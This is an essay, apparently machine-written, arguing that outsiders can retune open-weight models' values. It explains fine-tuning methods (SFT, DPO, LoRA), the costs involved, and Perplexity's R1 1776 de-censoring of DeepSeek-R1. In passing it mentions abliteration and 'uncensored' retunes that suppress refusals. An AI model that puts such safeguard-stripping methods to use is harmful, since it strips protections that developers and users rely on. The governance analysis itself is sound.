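# Community fine-tunes of open-weight models as evidence that non-developers can set model values

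## The premise that only developers can set a model's values

A community fine-tune is a language model that someone other than its maker has trained further, usually to change how it answers. Hobbyists, university groups and companies make them from models that developers have published for download. Some fine-tunes only add a skill, such as better command of a neglected language. Others change what the model refuses, how it presents a political dispute, or what it prioritizes when it gives advice. Fine-tunes of this second kind are relevant to the AI governance question of whether only the company that builds a model can decide its values.

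In this debate, a model's values are the stable pattern in what it refuses, endorses, plays down and prioritizes. The term implies nothing about whether the model has an inner life.

### Open weights, pretraining and post-training

A language model consists mostly of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. There are often billions of them. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface (an API). It can also publish them, which makes the model open-weight and lets anyone with suitable hardware run, copy and alter it. Under the definition in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), the weights only have to be widely available. The code and training data may stay private, and the licence may restrict use. Kapoor and colleagues stress that publication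 is irreversible, because the developer can stop distributing copies but cannot recall the ones people already have.

The original developer is the organisation that first trained and released the model. Retuning is any further training or editing by someone else. The most common form is fine-tuning, which continues training on a relatively small set of chosen examples.

Original developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). It can then continue almost any text in almost any voice, but it does not yet work well as an assistant. In post-training, which covers all later training, the model learns to follow instructions, refuse some of them, and show a consistent character. The developer may train it on curated pairs of requests and good replies, or ask people which of several replies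 they prefer and use those preferences as a reward signal, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Post-training, the second stage, changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it does not add a separate part that could be taken out. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) includes the common belief that this stage puts a filter on a neutral core. Anyone who has the weights also has the model's values and can retrain them. But removing the developer's choices does not uncover a neutral model, and a change aimed at one behaviour may disturb others.

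### Why every released assistant has defaults

A default is how a model behaves for a user who has changed nothing. An assistant asked whether rent control works can decline to answer, lay out both sides, report what most economists think, or argue a case. Each of these responses, including declining, is a stance of some kind.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, uses a request to debate politics to explain why it includes default instructions. It acknowledges that a model might in theory work out the right approach from general principles, but calls this impractical and says it would make behaviour less predictable. OpenAI's post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) defines defaults as "overridable starting points" and adds that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics.

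Developers do not set every default on purpose, though. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. In a fresh conversation, each model then rated how favourable its own description was. The ratings varied with the model's region of origin and the language of the question. The researchers list the choice of training data and post-training among the decisions that can build in a viewpoint, "intentionally or inadvertently", and doubt that full neutrality is possible.

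The language of a question can have a large effect. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) measured which country's institutions an answer assumes. American models assumed an American framework in 43% of their answers to English questions and in under 1% of their answers to Chinese ones. Chinese models assumed a Chinese framework in 51% of answers in Chinese and 3% in English. It is very unlikely that anyone at these companies deliberately chose that pattern.

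Other defaults favour the company that made the model. In a pre-registered experiment, *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) gave 206 negative news stories about AI companies to 21 models from seven companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own company's controversies more positively than other models did. The experiment did not establish whether anyone intended this. Assistants also have defaults when they give ordinary personal advice. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) names post-training as one plausible reason why they tend to validate the person asking, hedge, and steer away from possible harm.

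### The argument in steps

From the fact that defaults are unavoidable, a short argument leads to the authority of the companies that set them:

1. Any released assistant will have some default values, so somebody has to choose them or accept whatever training happens to produce.
2. Only AI developers can practically set the default values of models.
3. So developers may set them.

The second step, the feasibility premise, is an empirical claim, and community fine-tunes are evidence about it. The third step is a moral claim that requires a further principle, roughly that if something must be done and only one party can do it, that party may do it. Someone can accept the feasibility premise and still reject this principle.

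Hardly anyone states the second step outright, and developers' documents mostly take it for granted. *Claude’s Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes the values the company intends for its Claude models. It says that in creating Claude, Anthropic "inevitably shapes" its personality, and that "even inaction is a kind of action". Read strictly, this supports the first step more than the second, because Anthropic's unavoidable influence does not imply that nobody else could have any. For Claude the two steps are nearly equivalent, because Anthropic does not publish the weights. Anthropic also acknowledges in the document that it has a commercial incentive that might affect which traits it brings out in Claude, and that an idealised actor in an idealised world would be doing this differently.

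OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come only from the Spec and its detailed policies, and only OpenAI can supply instructions at the system level below them. Business customers rank next, followed by users, and both can override many defaults. OpenAI therefore lets others steer much of the model's behavior, but it sets the defaults and the limits on changing them. A user who changes a default in one conversation does not change it for other users.

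In a talk at Yale Law School that March, Joe Carlsmith (2026), a co-author of the Anthropic document, said that a constitution can serve as instructions to a model, but that its more important use is in creating and grading training data. A person who only types instructions to a model cannot use a constitution in that second way. Carlsmith, who was speaking for himself, was not defending a developer monopoly. He spoke of "a rich ecosystem of different approaches" and of democratic processes that might one day take up such documents.

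Critics of the companies often also assume that only developers can set a model's values. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the law professor Abiri (2026) anticipates the reply that "Someone has to decide, and Anthropic is at least deciding thoughtfully." He rejects it because it confuses transparency with legitimacy; publishing a document does not make a company answerable to the people the document affects. But he does not dispute that the company sets the values. He sums up the situation as "Anthropic decides", and his remedy is public authority over what companies train into their models. He does not discuss outsiders retraining a model themselves. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) likewise treats the rules that model providers write as "de facto public authority", exercised without the usual public authorisation.

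An experiment from 2023 complicates the word "set". Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an outside partner, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI should follow. According to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023), the answers yielded 75 principles, against the 58 that Anthropic's staff had written, and about half overlapped. The company then trained a small model on each list. So the public did the choosing and the developer did the training. Choosing values and training them in are separate jobs, and nothing technical obliges developers to do the first. The feasibility premise has to rest on the second. (Anthropic also kept a third job, deciding what to ship. Abiri complains that its 2026 constitution does not mention the experiment.)

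Most of the people who deny the premise come from the debate over open release. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reports a common argument that publishing models spreads influence over AI beyond the major labs, and quotes Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, an image-model company, as saying "We trust people, and we trust the community". In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues addressed values more directly, writing that developers of closed models decide unilaterally what counts as acceptable behaviour, whereas people who build on open models "can modify them to specify alternative behavior".

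Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored models (variants retuned to refuse less than the original), puts it more combatively. In *Uncensored Models*, an undated post that works from Meta's first LLaMA models of 2023, he writes that "every demographic and interest group deserves their model". He wants "composable alignment", in which people start from a model without built-in refusals and add their own values. He grants that OpenAI's choices are "pretty good" for a general service that anyone can open in a browser, but he objects to everyone having to live under them.

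### A strong version and a weaker one

Kapoor and colleagues qualify their own claim by noting that even when the weights are public, lack of expertise and the price of computing may keep people from using them. This suggests two versions of the feasibility premise. The strong version is that no outsider can set a model's values, and the weaker one is that outsiders cannot do it well enough, cheaply enough or for enough people.

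One sound counterexample would refute the strong version, and R1 1776, the search company Perplexity's retuned version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, is an obvious candidate. No single example can refute the weaker version, because it is a claim about degree. It also combines several separate claims, since retuning might turn out to be cheap but shoddy, or excellent and still reach almost nobody. Someone defending developers' discretion could give up the strong version without losing much, because the policy question is mostly about the values ordinary users encounter.

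The evidence is also limited in scope, because retuning a model requires either its weights or the developer's permission. Kapoor and colleagues note that as of January 2024 OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5, a closed model, but that such arrangements tend to be more restrictive and more costly, and work only as the developer has built them. Evidence from open-weight models can therefore show that people other than the original developers know how to change a model's values, but not that they can change a closed model, because the decision not to release its weights keeps them out however skilled they are.

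### Five levels of value change

A lot of the disagreement about this premise comes from people using "changing a model's values" to mean tasks of very different sizes.

1. Stopping a refusal. A crime novelist asks for a chapter in a murderer's voice and the model declines. After retuning it writes the chapter.
2. Changing answers on chosen topics. A student asks about a disputed border. The original model recites one government's position, and the retuned one explains that two governments claim the land.
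3. Installing a chosen set of values. A trade union trains a model so that its advice about contracts, overtime and redundancy puts the worker's interest first, including on questions that nobody wrote into the training examples.
4. Making it hold reliably. The union's model still gives that advice when a member asks in Polish, argues with it for twenty messages, or runs a quantized copy, one that stores the parameters at lower precision to fit a cheaper computer.
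5. Making it the default for many users. Someone who has never heard of the union opens the assistant that came with their phone, changes nothing, and gets advice of that kind.

The first four levels concern what one copy of a model does. The fifth concerns distribution and does not presuppose the fourth, because a company can distribute a model with badly anchored values to millions of people. It is not settled which level a counterexample must reach. If refusing counts as a value, stopping a refusal is enough to refute the strong version of the premise. A stricter standard would require the third level, where the outsider has decided what the model favours, whereas at the first they may only have deleted something. The stricter standard seems better, because a model that refuses nothing still describes politicians warmly or coldly and still assumes one country's court system.

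### Cost, skill and reliability

Cost is the money, computing time and paid human work that a retuning takes. It has to include writing or collecting the examples and testing the result, since the price of the final training run alone can make a project look far cheaper than it was. Skill is what the people involved must already know, and in particular whether a patient amateur can do the work with published tools or it needs a research team. Reliability is how consistently the retuned model shows the intended values across topics, wordings and languages, and under pressure from users. It also includes whether the model keeps its other abilities and the restrictions its new maker meant to leave alone. Lin similarly recommends testing for regressions and value shifts after any fine-tuning.

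Cost bears directly on the "cheaply enough" part of the weaker version of the premise, and reliability bears on the "well enough" part. The skill required limits how many people could do the work at all. None of these measures shows how many users a model reaches, so the fifth level needs evidence about distribution and use.

The available evidence consists of case reports, counts of published models, and controlled experiments. A case report can show that someone did a thing once, and sometimes what they spent, but its author is often the person who made the model, who picks the tests and has a reason to announce success. Counts of published models show how common an activity is, but not whether the models work as labelled, and a model that nobody runs counts as much as a popular one. Controlled experiments compare a model before and after a known change, so they are the best guide to cause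 and reliability. However, researchers often use small models and narrow tests, and the results may not hold for a large assistant in daily use.

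## How a released model is retuned and what the work costs

Someone retuning a model usually downloads it and decides what a good answer looks like. They then collect between a few hundred and tens of thousands of such answers and run a program that adjusts the weights until the model tends to answer that way. The main methods are the same ones original developers use in post-training, and free software implements them.

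### Training on chosen answers

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Each example pairs a request, x, with an answer that somebody has approved. The program goes through the approved answer token by token, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training lowers a number called the loss, which is large when the approved tokens have low probabilities:

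loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

In this formula, yₜ is the t-th token of the approved answer, P is the probability the model gives it after reading the request and the earlier tokens, and the sum covers the whole answer. A token with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1. The program works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to the next examples. It often goes through the file several times.

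Pretraining uses the same loss as fine-tuning, on far more text. The loss has no term for values, so a trade union that wants a model to put workers first can't enter that as a setting. It has to supply example answers that put workers first, perhaps guided by a written constitution, and hope that the model learns that priority and not just the wording.

### Training on preferences

People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses such choices to train a separate reward model that predicts which answer people prefer. The language model then generates answers, and training reinforces the ones with high predicted rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) called this procedure complex and often unstable, and introduced a method, DPO, that gets the same result without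 the reward model. DPO is now a standard option at commercial fine-tuning services.

The derivation starts from the usual goal, which is to earn a high reward without drifting too far from the starting model. A number β sets the penalty for drifting. Under that goal the best possible model has a known form: take each answer's probability under the starting model, multiply it by e raised to the power of reward/β, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward shows that an answer's reward depends on how much more likely the new model makes it than the starting model did. The rescaling term is very expensive to calculate, but it is the same for any two answers to one request, so it cancels when the formula compares them. The result is a loss that needs only the pairs of answers and two copies of the model:

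loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

In this formula, x is the request, y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, and π₀ is the probability that the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage, gives to it. All logarithms are natural. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

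Suppose β is 0.1 and a pair of answers concerns a disputed border. Relative to the reference model, training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2, making that answer about seven times as likely, and lowered the log-probability of the rejected answer by 3, making that one about a twentieth as likely. The difference between the two changes is 2 − (−3) = 5, and multiplying by β gives a margin of 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss is about 0.47. Before training, both changes were zero and the loss was 0.69.

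In each update, DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make a model degenerate. DPO did at least as well as the existing methods in their experiments on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. These results are decent evidence for the method, but none of the tasks tested whether a model had acquired a coherent set of values.

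The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so training can reduce it by making the rejected answer rarer without making the preferred one more common. A model can therefore learn to stop reciting one government's line and instead say something nobody chose. This is one reason to do supervised fine-tuning first, as is usual. If no such fine-tuned model is available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend making one by training on the preferred answers.

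### Adapters and merged models

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory and produces a new file as large as the original model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids both problems. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices beside it, B and A, whose product is the change:

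W = W₀ + BA

B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins. The person running the training picks the rank, which is the number of columns in B and rows in A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, for a total of 131,072 numbers, or about 0.8% as many. Together, these added matrices are called the adapter.

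Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. When they adapted only some of the matrices, at rank 4, the file that held the change shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. So a person can publish a change to a model's behaviour as a file the size of a few photographs, and anyone who has the original model can apply it. Users can also add the change to the model's weights and later subtract it to get the original back.

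Vendors disagree about what adapters can't do, and they have a commercial interest in the question. *Own Your AI*, Fireworks AI's launch post for a service that offers both methods, claims that full fine-tuning can change behaviour in ways that adapters cannot. Thinking Machines, whose fine-tuning service Tinker trains only adapters, has published research showing that adapters match full fine-tuning if they cover all layers and the dataset is modest, according to Huynh's summary in *Tinker Model Pricing* (2026). The two claims can be reconciled. A few tens of thousands of examples of how to answer is a modest dataset, so an adapter is probably enough for most value retuning, but teaching a model a new language may well need full fine-tuning.

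People also merge whole models. In the simplest case, they average the corresponding weights of two fine-tuned versions of the same original. They can also subtract the original's weights from one version's, which isolates what fine-tuning changed, and add the difference to a second version. Merging is very cheap because it needs no examples or training run, but the two versions' answers are a poor guide to how the merged model will handle a contested question. Other methods edit selected weights directly, without training on example answers. One of these, abliteration, suppresses a model's trained tendency to refuse, and hobbyists have partly automated it.

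### The arithmetic of a frontier-size run

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, the same number as DeepSeek-R1, the model Perplexity retuned. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it activates only some of its sub-networks for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 37 billion parameters are active per token.

Fine-tuning a model of this size on 40,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would cost an estimated $12 in computation. By a common approximation, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so training 37 billion active parameters on 40 million tokens takes about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations. A data-centre GPU that sustains an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in roughly 6 hours, at the rental price of $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumes.

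The same formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.3 million GPU-hours for pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's report puts that stage at 2.664 million GPU-hours and $5.3 million, so the estimate is about 14% too low, which is close enough for this purpose. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a more detailed formula and predicts about 2.5 million hours. By the first formula, one pass over the 40,000 examples takes about 1/370,000 of the computation used for pretraining.

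DeepSeek's own post-training took about 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000, which is 0.2% of the reported total. This weakens the idea that only a developer can set a model's values because models are expensive to build. Nearly all the money went into earlier training, which an outsider gets for free by downloading the model. However, the figures leave out DeepSeek's earlier research and trial runs, and some developers have since spent far more on post-training. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists about 258,000 GPU-hours and $530,000 for the reinforcement learning stage of MiniMax-M1, another large Chinese model. An outsider who starts from the finished model also gets the results of that stage for free, and pays only for the changes they want to make.

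But the $12 figure is misleading because it ignores memory. Full fine-tuning commonly needs 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for the calculated change, and 12 for a high-precision copy of the weight and the running averages that steady the training. All 671 billion parameters count, including the inactive ones, so the total is 10.7 terabytes. That fills 134 GPUs of 80 gigabytes each before the program loads any text. In theory, these GPUs would finish the six GPU-hours of work in under three minutes, but the renter also pays for the time it takes to get them all running together.

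Full fine-tuning can take less than the conventional 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Fireworks says it can fully fine-tune Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, on 64 newer GPUs, which works out to no more than 11.5 bytes per parameter. At the company's list price, those GPUs cost $832 an hour. Training an adapter takes much less memory because the frozen weights need only 2 bytes each, though they still fill 17 GPUs of 80 gigabytes each unless someone quantizes them.

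Examples for a reasoning model are also longer than 1,000 tokens, because the model writes out its working before it answers. If each example ran to 8,000 tokens, the computation would rise about eightfold, to about 50 GPU-hours, and somebody would first have to generate and check the working. Retuning a model to add knowledge takes even more computation. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists about 76,000 GPU-hours for Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B, a version of Meta's Llama for Southeast Asian languages. The model's developers continued its pretraining on 200 billion tokens and then trained it on nearly 17 million pairs of instructions and answers. Someone who only wants different answers on contested topics needs far less data and computation.

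### What hosted services charge

Few people who retune a large model set up the GPUs themselves. Hosted services keep popular open-weight models loaded, train them on a file the customer uploads, and charge by the token. Fireworks AI's listed prices in late 2026 ranged from $2.14 per million training tokens for Qwen 3.6 35B, a medium-sized model, to $32.55 for Kimi K3. GLM 5.3 cost $14.58, and the latest DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $4.98.

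That list has no training price for an 8-billion-parameter model, so the best comparison between small and large models uses rates from July 2026. Huynh gives Tinker's rates after a price rise that month, and Morph's *Fireworks AI Pricing* gives Fireworks' size-based rates for the same month. The last column shows the cost of one pass over the 40 million tokens at each rate.

| Service and date | Model | Per million training tokens | 40 million tokens |
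|---|---|---|---|
| Tinker, July 2026 | Qwen3-8B, adapter | $0.44 | $18 |
| Tinker, July 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.1, adapter | $3.72 | $149 |
| Tinker, July 2026 | Kimi-K2.6, adapter | $4.84 | $194 |
| Fireworks, July 2026 | Up to 16 billion parameters, adapter | $0.50 | $20 |
| Fireworks, July 2026 | Over 300 billion parameters, adapter | $10.00 | $400 |
| Fireworks, July 2026 | Over 300 billion parameters, full fine-tuning | $20.00 | $800 |
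| Fireworks, late 2026 | Kimi K3 | $32.55 | $1,302 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 has 84 times as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter model but costs about eight times as much to train on Tinker. Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup* explains that the cost of a mixture-of-experts model depends on its number of active parameters, and DeepSeek-V3.1 has fewer than five times as many of those as the small model. Fireworks charged 20 times as much for its largest size class as for its smallest, and it doubled its rates for preference training with DPO. Even so, a full DPO run on one of the largest models would have cost $1,600, which a small charity or a determined hobbyist could pay.

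Rates for small models are similar across providers. *Together AI Fine-tuning Pricing 2026*, from the price-comparison site Costbench, lists a rate of $0.48 for training adapters on models of up to 16 billion parameters at Together AI, another hosting company. Together AI charges at least $4 for most jobs and bills for validation text as well as training text. In July Tinker raised its training rates by about 10% and its rates for generating text by about 50%.

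Retuning an 8-billion-parameter model can cost even less. Huynh estimates that an adapter run on one rented GPU costs about $0.09 per million tokens, or under $4 for the 40 million tokens. The estimate assumes working training code and a GPU that is never idle. Huynh's employer, Beam, rents out GPUs, so it has an interest in this comparison. A 671-billion-parameter model cannot run on one such GPU. Huynh concedes that Tinker is the better choice for the largest models, because the customer would otherwise have to coordinate many machines and recover from their failures.

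### Data, failed runs, testing and hosting

The training bill covers only one run, which hardly ever produces the result people want. Huynh mentions a published tutorial in which someone trained Qwen3-8B on 7,244 examples for about $25, including failed attempts, but warns against treating that as a benchmark. Repeated attempts cost more on a large model. Ten attempts on DeepSeek-V3.1 at Tinker's rate would cost about $1,500, and ten on Kimi K3 about $13,000.

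Even then, people's time can easily be the larger expense. Checking 40,000 examples at one minute each takes 667 hours, which costs more than $13,000 at an assumed $20 an hour. Costbench's *OpenAI Fine-tuning vs Together AI Fine-tuning Pricing* puts data preparation at $3,000 to $8,000 of labour, a rough figure but of the same order. This cost barely depends on the size of the model, so once somebody has paid for a good dataset, using it on a frontier-size model may add only about a tenth to the cost of the first run.

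People who retune a model can save labour by having another model write the training examples. Much of the content then comes from that other model's defaults, so anyone who doesn't check the examples may give the retuned model values they have never looked at.

Testing also requires people. Perplexity's *R1 1776* model card reports that the company put together more than 1,000 multilingual examples to test its retuned model, and used both human annotators and language models as judges. That tested one narrow kind of change. Testing whether a model puts workers first across thousands of ordinary questions is harder, because the testers have to agree on what a good answer would be.

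The costs of small and large models differ most in hosting. An 8-billion-parameter model quantized to 4 bits takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. A 671-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter needs about eight of the 141-gigabyte GPUs that Fireworks rents at $8 an hour each. Running them around the clock costs about $46,000 a month, far more than any training run in the table. Shared hosting costs much less, because one loaded copy of the original model can serve many customers' adapters. Someone who publishes the retuned weights for others to run pays no hosting costs, but each user then needs the hardware or a host.

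### The skill that the services still require

Hosted services have removed most of the need for engineering. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Together AI's browser tool is meant to make fine-tuning approachable for nontechnical users, and Together AI's example for people who write code takes only a few lines. Fireworks offers three options for different levels of skill. For teams without machine learning infrastructure, an automated agent formats the data, picks a model, tries out settings, writes tests and deploys the result, but it trains only adapters. Engineers can bring formatted data and choose a method, and research teams can write their own training program. VentureBeat describes Tinker as a low-level tool for researchers who want control over the training process, and stresses that it is not drag-and-drop.

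Full training of the largest models is still specialist work, especially with reinforcement learning. Fireworks explains that mixture-of-experts models are numerically fragile because a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different sub-network, which affects the later layers too. If the training software and the software that runs the model round numbers differently, the training signal partly reflects that mismatch. Few amateurs could diagnose this problem, but they mostly don't need to if they rent a service that has already solved it.

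Most of the remaining skill is judgment about the data and the starting point. Thinking Machines advises customers who want a model for a particular task to start from one that has already been through post-training, and to use a raw pretrained model only for research or if they will run all of post-training themselves. That advice suits a customer-support bot, but a model retuned this way to change its values keeps the original developer's defaults wherever the new examples don't cover. Starting from the raw model avoids many of those defaults but requires doing all the post-training, which takes far more data and experience than changing a model's answers on a few topics.

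## Two companies' retunings of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and users outside China soon found that it would not talk freely about Tiananmen Square or Taiwan. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that China requires developers to build models that uphold "Core Socialist Values". Within three months, Perplexity and Microsoft had each retuned the full 671-billion-parameter model to answer questions on such topics and published the new weights. Both companies reported success. Outside researchers then tested Perplexity's version, R1 1776, in ways that Perplexity had not.

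### How the original model handled Chinese politics

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, after discarding any that other companies' models flagged as harmful. About 90% came from Reddit and Twitter posts, and GPT-4o wrote the rest. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of the prompts, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship. For the other 97.3%, R1 skipped the reasoning it normally writes out and recited a stock passage favourable to the Chinese government, for example that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times.

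R1's censorship also varied by language and task. When Naseh and colleagues translated the same prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. It censored nothing when they asked it to summarise or translate articles on the same subjects.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1 with a set of mostly Western models on 100 questions about China and 100 about American politics. R1's answers were distinctive on China but not on American politics. Answers from a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon Web Services were not distinctive on either topic, so how a host runs a model may also affect its answers. R1's distinctive political defaults were therefore fairly narrow, which made it easier to retune than a model whose values differed on everything.

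### How Perplexity made R1 1776

Perplexity released R1 1776 on 18 February 2025. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes the company's account of how it built the training dataset. Human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. Perplexity then built a multilingual classifier to recognise text about those topics, and searched its users' queries for ones the classifier flagged with high confidence. It kept only queries from users who had agreed to let the company train on them, and removed those that contained personal information, which left 40,000 prompts.

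Perplexity then paired each prompt with a factual reply and a chain of reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on the pairs. The reasoning was probably important, because R1's censored replies skipped it and the new examples showed the model working through a sensitive question like any other.

According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity said finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of its biggest challenges, but did not disclose where it got them. This is the most serious gap in the public record, because the model learned its new values from those answers. Human specialists may have written them, or another language model with its own defaults may have generated them.

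Perplexity also gives no cost, hardware or staffing figures on the model card. The computation was probably cheap for a company of its size, going by the arithmetic for a 40,000-example run. But Perplexity had a large supply of real questions from users of its search service, which a hobbyist would not have.

*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that in Perplexity's own test of about 1,000 prompts, the original R1 censored about 85% and R1 1776 censored none. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model behind R1, censored about 73%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 5% and GPT-4o none. Perplexity also compared R1 1776 with the original on four public English-language benchmarks of knowledge, reading and mathematics. The scores differed by a few tenths of a point, except on competition mathematics problems, where R1 1776 scored 79.8% and R1 scored 80.96%.

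### Answering freely and answering accurately

Naseh and colleagues sent all 10,030 of their prompts to R1 1776 through Perplexity's API and found no refusals and no stock passages. They had chosen the prompts because R1 tended to censor them, so the result strongly supports Perplexity's main claim, at least in English. Perplexity did not build R1, but it replaced DeepSeek's defaults on these topics. If changing a model's answers on chosen topics counts as setting some of its values, this also refutes the strong version of the feasibility premise.

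R1 1776's answers were not always good, however. Naseh and colleagues had found a way to get the original R1 to answer through prompting alone, so they could compare the two models' answers. For 600 prompts, they asked two OpenAI models which answer was more accurate. o3 chose the original R1's answer in 62.5% of cases, and GPT-4.1 did so in 58.2%. With 600 prompts, either gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the judges were language models, which make factual mistakes of their own, and the researchers were comparing R1 1776 with a method they had invented.

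In one of their examples, R1 1776 wrongly described the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for constitutional democracy. His activism began in the late 1970s, and he signed the charter but did not write it. The original R1 got this right once it answered. Perplexity's test would not have caught the mistake because its judges rated replies for evasiveness and censorship, not accuracy.

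Naseh and colleagues also question whether retuning was worth the expense, since prompting alone got the original R1 to answer 97.9% of the prompts. They describe post-training a model of this size as beyond academic resources, though hosted services had made that much less true by 2026. Prompting is also a poor way to change a default, because it works only for people who know to do it, whereas R1 1776 answers without special prompting.

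### The refusals that came back with quantization

DeepSeek also released several smaller models under the R1 name. It made them by distillation, which means training an existing smaller model on a larger model's outputs. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, started from Meta's Llama. Perplexity also published a retuned version of it.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested the 70-billion-parameter R1 1776 with a program that searches for topics a model refuses, so the results did not depend on a list written in advance. The program made six requests about each candidate topic and counted the topic as refused if the model declined at least half of them. The researchers then grouped similar topics into clusters.

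The researchers ran the test on two copies of the model, one at the 16-bit precision Perplexity had published and one quantized to 8 bits. The 8-bit copy refused to discuss ten clusters of politically sensitive topics, including human rights, the COVID-19 pandemic, and Taiwan and Tibet, while the 16-bit copy refused none of them. When asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit copy reasoned about the question and described the protests and the crackdown. The 8-bit copy left its reasoning empty and gave the same kind of stock refusal as the original R1.

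Perplexity's paying customers had also encountered this problem. Rager and colleagues saw similar censorship in the company's live API, and a Perplexity engineer confirmed that the API was running a quantized version, which censored much more than the version the company had tested during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025, seven weeks after the release. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship through the same API, probably because they tested it after the fix.

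Rounding is a plausible explanation. Fine-tuning often spreads a new behaviour over many very small changes to the weights. An 8-bit format can store only 256 different values, so quantization rounds nearby weights to the same value. Suppose the storable values are 0.01 apart and fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.301 to 0.304. Quantization stores both as 0.30, so the change is lost. If enough of the changes are that small, the quantized model behaves partly like the model before retuning. Rager and colleagues documented the effect in only one family of models and did not test this explanation, so their finding does not show that quantization generally undoes retuning.

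The finding still weakens the case for R1 1776 at the fourth level, which is making a change hold reliably. Most people who run large models on their own hardware use quantized copies, because the full versions do not fit. Perplexity had tested one version and served another, and outsiders, not the company, documented the difference. But Perplexity repaired the service, so the problem seems to have been poor testing more than a limit on what retuning can do.

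### A disagreement about the distilled models

Two studies disagree about how much censorship DeepSeek's distilled models had to begin with. Naseh and colleagues ran their 10,030 prompts through six of the models and found censored replies to between 0.15% and 0.30% of them, mostly about Tiananmen Square. The 70-billion-parameter model had the lowest rate, about 15 prompts. Rager and colleagues found that the same model refused every politically sensitive cluster in their comparison.

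A third result is closer to the first. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) gave the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama a partisanship score of about 0.246, close to Claude Opus's 0.238, while the full R1 stood out as openly partisan.

The two teams measured different things, which explains some of the disagreement. Naseh and colleagues estimated how often a model censors questions that people might ask. Rager and colleagues mapped which clusters of topics a model censors, counting a cluster even if the model refuses only a few narrow topics within it. A model could therefore refuse some topics in a dozen clusters and still answer nearly everything that Reddit users want to know.

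The two teams' findings still conflict on one point. The model's reasoning was empty in almost all the refusals that Rager and colleagues examined, but Naseh and colleagues found no censored replies with empty reasoning from the 70-billion-parameter model. R1's behaviour is sensitive to how the conversation is set up, and the teams may have done this differently, but that is a guess.

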